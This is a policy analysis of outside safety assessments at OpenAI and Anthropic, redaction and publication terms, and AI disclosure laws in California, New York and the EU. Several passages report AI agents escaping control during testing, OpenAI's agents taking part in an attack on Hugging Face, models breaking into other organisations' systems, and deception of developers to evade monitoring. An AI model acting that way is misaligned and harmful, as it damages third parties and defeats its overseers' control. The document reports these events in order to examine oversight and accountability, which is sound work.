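| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw reasoning; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety-case documents |
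| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including any that its monitors missed | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire | How to monitor training and correct faults by analysing a model's internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, listed source code among the resources that assessors might receive, depending on what each needed. A few outsiders may therefore read some of the code that the 2010 commenter wanted everyone to have. But none of the four tasks concerns capture. The assessors will look for dangerous behaviour and weak safeguards, and nobody has asked them to examine who will receive the profits or how OpenAI's leaders would use a decisive lead.

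METR will study reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It will set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments within the run. Examining the largest run is reassuring because it prevents a company from choosing a small one that happened to go well. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. According to Mother Jones, METR had wanted its experimenters ideally to have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine also complained that OpenAI had not defined the "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" under which METR would work.

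#### Whom the assessors may talk to

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the six-week pilot, which was due to start in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening is easy to defend, since a spy inside the company could do great damage.

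OpenAI's control over whom its assessors can talk to is harder to justify. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months. OpenAI will choose which employees they can consult, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem could hardly raise it in confidence under this rule.

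Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the approved list, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

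#### What the assessors may publish

Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information from them, including evidence for the conclusions, but it cannot remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and says it is essential to the agreement.

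Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. The rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, but it also lets OpenAI keep an embarrassing fact out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can then tell readers that OpenAI declined.

Transluce controls the text of its report, although OpenAI can ask it to remove private information. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. IM1, the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, was used only internally. If Transluce found something similar in December, it could not publish the finding.

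Transluce will give the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee can halt a release under the agreement with California, so a secret finding could still protect people, though they would have to trust the committee to act on it.

Goodfire will publish findings as its work progresses, but OpenAI described its own researchers as the main audience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this arrangement looked much like contract work. He welcomed the agreements overall, because the partners were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to sign. He thought the agreements plausibly satisfied the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

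### METR's report on Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR much closer access for a different study. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI doing the research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. These questions matter because if AI speeds up its own development, a company could reach dangerous capabilities before anyone is ready for them.

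METR saw test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future one, measures of training efficiency, and figures for Anthropic's use of computing power. It also saw internal surveys and counts of staff and code, and conducted about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR asked for. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Two Anthropic researchers spent a great deal of time collecting and analysing data for the assessors. METR appreciated the help, but it relied on the company to assemble much of its evidence.

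METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its clearest evidence was an index of test scores that had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the cause was not a faster increase in computing power for training. With less certainty, it attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop the process within a year.

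METR found the staff's reports of their own productivity hard to interpret. Employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right, something else must have been holding back the company's overall progress, which had only doubled. METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information.

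METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and that the conclusions depended on the missing material.

#### How much a redacted report is worth

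Suppose a company says its AI is under control, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance this is true. The company would say so either way, so its statement alone does not change the observer's estimate. Now suppose an assessor examines the confidential evidence and, to use invented numbers, would endorse the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. An endorsement would then raise the observer's estimate to 75%.

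Publishing the evidence would let other experts check the assessor. If they exposed half of its mistaken endorsements and never overturned a correct one, a claim that survived would have about an 86% chance of being true. But an assessor that wanted to please the company might endorse 80% of false claims. Its endorsement would then raise the chance to only about 53%, hardly better than the company's own word.

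METR's report on Anthropic was clearly better than an assurance. METR had seen the evidence, and it told readers where the published case was incomplete. The report's conclusion was also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for slower progress, though it may have pleased the investors to whom the company was about to sell shares. Outsiders could then compare the finding with Anthropic's earlier promises. Ajeya Cotra of METR cited her colleagues' work and thought that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold that its scaling policy set for "dramatic acceleration".

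But readers could not repeat METR's reasoning. In a summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its staff disagreed about some of them. Another group with the same documents might have reached a different answer. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

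METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic are some reason to trust that judgement. In October 2025 METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It found that the company had marked its cuts accurately and that they were justified on balance. In May 2026 METR (2026) was much more critical, finding that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised its sample size, its framing and how little detail the questions captured. Anthropic still gave METR deep access three months later, which suggests that it was willing to hear criticism from an assessor it had chosen.

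### Who pays, who chooses and who edits

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR still accepts access to models from AI companies but no payment. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI will supply computing power, devices and a place to work. Other assessors have larger financial interests. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies, and NPR found that neither company's press releases addressed the possible conflict. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire is said to have declined.

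An assessor that refuses payment is still not independent if it needs the company's permission to do its next piece of work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that one aim of outside assessments is to "foster trust" in the company's own evaluations and safeguards. A company with that aim has a reason to prefer assessors who are usually satisfied with what they find. Even honest managers may find a sympathetic assessor easier to work with and invite it back.

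The companies can also limit an assessor's time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, five business days to test its Astra model before release, but gave it four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for assessors, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this.

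Assessors have accepted very different terms about who controls the text.

| Assessment | What the company could do to the published text |
|---|---|
| METR's pilot with several companies, February to March 2026 | Remove or anonymise its own private information, or leave the pilot without anyone announcing it |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve or refuse the whole post |
| METR's study of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Remove any private information, but not METR's overall conclusions about risk |
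| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Ask for the removal of private information, and prevent any results about internal-only models |

METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR useful access, including to a version of the model without safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning. But an approval rule is worse for readers than redaction, because an assessor that needs approval may drop a criticism before anyone objects to it, without leaving the visible gap that a redaction would.

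An assessment can also mislead the public if companies can withdraw from it secretly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that no company could veto the report on the pilot, which METR considered a meaningful improvement. But any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out. If the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to withdraw, a report on those that stay will make the industry look safer than it is. An assessor could avoid this by naming the participants at the start.

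Independence also depends on the company's own staff, because outsiders rarely know which documents to ask for. Tomek Korbak, who no longer works at OpenAI, was its technical contact for the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, he wrote that the November agreements contradicted Altman's pledge and treated auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. A technical contact has to help outsiders find fault with the employer's work. If colleagues come to think that candour will harm their careers, an assessor may receive every document it requests but not learn that more important ones exist.

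### Who should decide what to withhold?

Companies have good reasons to keep private some of what assessors see. A published description of an unrepaired security flaw, for example, would help attackers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts to METR's report in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had made the right decision.

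His safety argument is plausible, since a reckless competitor would want an account of how to accelerate AI research. But Anthropic would want to hide the same details if it cared only about money. Readers cannot tell which reason led to a particular cut, or whether either reason justified cutting as much as Anthropic did.

An opinion column in Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with expertise in security decide what to leave out of the public version of an assessment when publication might cause harm. The public version would still include the assessor's conclusion, the reasons for the cuts and a note of any serious disagreement. The assessor would control its technical conclusions, and the company could correct errors, supply more evidence and point out information that would create a real security risk if published.

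Such a reviewer might have approved many of Anthropic's cuts. Readers would still have benefited, because someone with no shares in the company would have considered each cut. The reviewer could also have looked for less drastic options, such as publishing a range instead of an exact figure or describing a method without the details needed to copy it.

The proposal would fail if the company alone appointed the reviewer, since that would bring back the original problem. A government could make the appointment, but officials may want to protect a national champion or keep its discoveries from foreign rivals. The company and the assessor could instead agree on a reviewer before the work begins, when neither knows which findings will be embarrassing. Anyone else who reads the full report could also leak it, though one reviewer adds little to that risk at a company with thousands of employees.

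A reviewer who only decides what to publish would not find out whether METR had interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. Checking this would require Anthropic to show the full report to a second group of researchers and let them publish whether they agreed with METR. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress demand the full report from Anthropic.

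## What must developers disclose by law, and does open release excuse them?

OpenAI and Anthropic could choose their assessors and negotiate what the assessors published because no law required otherwise. Lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026.

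### Three sets of rules

All three laws identify the models of greatest concern by the computing power used to train them. The American laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. The EU law also covers much smaller models, and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

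By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Its developer would have the EU's heaviest duties but none under the two American laws.

The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the EU's AI Act.

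| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for large companies | The same, if the model is available in New York | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties for systemic risk |
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same | A summary of the training data |
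| What only officials see | Serious incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours; similar summaries; details of ownership | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents if the model poses systemic risk |
| Protection for whistleblowers | For staff who work on serious risks | None in this law | Under the EU's general whistleblower law |
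| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. A framework must explain how the company will recognise dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it will apply and how it will manage models it uses only internally. The state's attorney general can sue a company that does not follow its framework. Before 2026, a company that broke a safety policy of this kind risked little more than bad publicity.

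However, the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also has an incentive to write vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to break. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

California's fines also do little to deter false promises. The maximum fine, $1 million, is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that can be fined. The EU could fine a company with yearly revenue of €20 billion up to €600 million.

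The chance of being caught may also be low. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

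Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report written with twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law as a first step. Legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, and those who wait may leave the public exposed, so SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. The report still wants California to strengthen outside assessment and make sure that officials hear about enough of the serious incidents. (One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.)

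None of the three laws does much about capture, because they deal with catastrophes, copyright and model safety, not with who will receive a developer's profits. New York will require large developers to name some of their owners, but only to the state's financial regulator.

### The incident that nobody had to report

In California, the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) explains that the state may share them with legislators and the governor, and may first remove what companies call trade secrets. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, will produce an anonymised yearly summary. The legislature kept the reports secret because, it said, releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

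The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a larger gap. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part, but a state official told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 counts only four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage
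- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The last of the four definitions does not apply during a test designed to provoke the deception. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and asked how often models had behaved like this at companies that did not disclose it. The shorter deadline in New York's RAISE Act would not have helped, because that law uses the same four definitions.

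The public therefore learned the details from OpenAI and the outside investigators it admitted. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They looked only at events from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for attempts to get past another company's security. OpenAI had opposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

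SB 53 protects some employees who report what their company does not. They must be responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and must reasonably believe that there is a specific and substantial danger or that the company has broken the law. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

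California's SB 53 does not protect an engineer who notices a problem but has no responsibility for safety, so that engineer must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. The EU's whistleblower law sometimes protects people who do this, for example when officials have failed to act on a report. New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protection and a requirement for outside audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

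### New rules for auditors

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to use any. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) that California had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, despite several attempts.

Newsom has since signed two bills about auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which must show that they have expertise, use credible methods and are independent of the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the SB 813 framework, which takes effect on 1 January, as voluntary. California will therefore help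 developers find qualified auditors without requiring them to hire one.

Illinois passed the first American law requiring outside safety auditors in 2026, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

In June, Anthropic also proposed that the law should require developers of advanced AI to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report and publish a review, including a judgement on whether the company's redactions were appropriate. Evaluators would no longer have to negotiate for the right to publish, and could criticise the company freely as long as they kept confidential information secret.

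A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent review nationally. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its sponsors introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It would require published information about models, plans for managing risk and reports of serious incidents, and the duties would depend on the developer's size. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new Commerce Department official could license the independent assessors, and that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk".

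The bill had not had a hearing by mid-September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for one in November and thought parts of a wider AI package could reach the House floor in December. A co-sponsor's office said the federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Federal law could give California the compulsory audits it lacks, but could also remove the states' power to respond if federal enforcement was weak.

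### The EU's exemption for open models

EU lawmakers treated open release as a partial substitute for disclosure. A model qualifies if its licence lets people use, study, change and redistribute it, and if its developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use to research or require some commercial users to obtain a separate licence. The revenue conditions on Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would probably disqualify them.

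| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
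| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

The AI Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, say open models support research, innovation and economic growth. They also say a developer provides a high level of transparency by publishing the weights and accompanying information. A company that wants to build on an open model can examine it without waiting for the developer to send documents. The exemption also helps volunteers and university groups, who might stop publishing models if they had to meet the same requirements as Google.

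The lawmakers kept the duties on copyright and training data because, as the recitals acknowledge, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about either. The same reasoning counts against exempting open developers from preparing documentation for regulators, which includes how they trained the model, where the data came from and how much computing power and energy they used. Outsiders cannot recover most of this from the weights. The exemption makes more sense for the documentation meant for other companies, which mostly helps them understand and use the model.

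A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj reports in a legal commentary that xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that it unconstitutionally takes trade secrets and compels speech. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries. If xAI wins, other American disclosure laws could face similar challenges.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption because publishing it does not replace testing it or reducing its dangers. The recitals add that the necessary measures may be harder to take after an open release, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

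Some of this rule's duties hardly fit an open model. A developer cannot protect weights from theft after giving them to everyone, and will often not know about an incident on somebody else's computer. The rule could therefore discourage companies from publishing large models even when release would do more good than harm. But the developer can still test the model and decide whether its risks are acceptable before release, when that decision matters most.

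California's SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It defines deployment as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. A large developer that releases a frontier model openly must therefore publish the same safety report as one that sells access. The evidence better supports California's approach to safety information, because downloading a model does not reveal what tests its developer ran or why the developer thought the results were good enough.

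### What companies publish in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, measures how much companies disclose. For the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how each company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Some companies supplied information, and the researchers searched public documents for the rest.

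| Company | Score out of 100 | Were the weights of its main model open? |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | No |
| Google | 41 | No |
| OpenAI | 35 | No |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Yes |
| xAI | 14 | No |

The 13 companies scored about 41 on average, compared with 58 in 2024. The researchers changed some of the questions and companies, so the drop does not prove that the same companies became that much more secretive. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and their models' effects on society.

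Three major publishers of open weights, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged about 30 on the index, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged about 41. IBM publishes both its weights and nearly everything else the index covers, but publishing weights does not in itself lead companies to disclose the rest. This weakens the EU's argument that an open release already provides a high level of transparency.

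The index gives equal weight to every question and measures only disclosure, so a company could score highly by publishing a frank account of a dangerous model. It also predates SB 53, so it cannot show whether legal duties have made companies more open.

### Examination by the government alone

The federal government took a different approach in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework. Companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require a licence.

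On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that companies now face a licensing system in practice.

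Unlike readers of a published report, government officials can test a model before the public has it, compare the results with secret intelligence and stop a release. They can also examine a method for making weapons without telling anyone else how it works.

But outsiders do not learn what the officials found, so this is not public examination. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without that information, people cannot judge whether officials hold all companies to the same standard, or whether a company has satisfied them by making its model safer or by pleasing the president. A company can also imply that the government has approved its model, although nobody outside can check what the tests covered.

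The government could publish more without revealing anything dangerous, as its testing centre, CAISI, has already done for Kimi K3. It could at least name the models it has tested, describe the kinds of test and say whether it asked for changes.

### The first enforcement cases

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance, a general doctrine about conduct that endangers the community, and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither ground depends on SB 53, which had not required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

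According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. A month earlier, Fortune had counted 19 published cases. OpenAI and the state may have counted differently, but the gap suggests that OpenAI's voluntary disclosures left out many cases.

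California says it still does not know the full extent of the problem. In its complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

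Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct. No court has yet tested the state's allegations. OpenAI replied that it was cooperating with Bonta, but that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company had identified. It has published a technical report on the attack and an independent report, and says it has notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

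The suit is some evidence that California is not too protective of its AI industry to enforce the law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. But Bonta sued only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack. A company that kept a similar incident secret might avoid both a lawsuit and bad publicity, which is a reason to make reporting such incidents compulsory.

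On 4 December Bloomberg reported, via Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had already disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems (three in Anthropic's case). By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models, but it had not published any findings.

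The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself, so it could learn much more than either company has chosen to reveal. It can also restrict the models' sale. Its case may depend on whether the AI Act applies to models that are still in development. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escapes.
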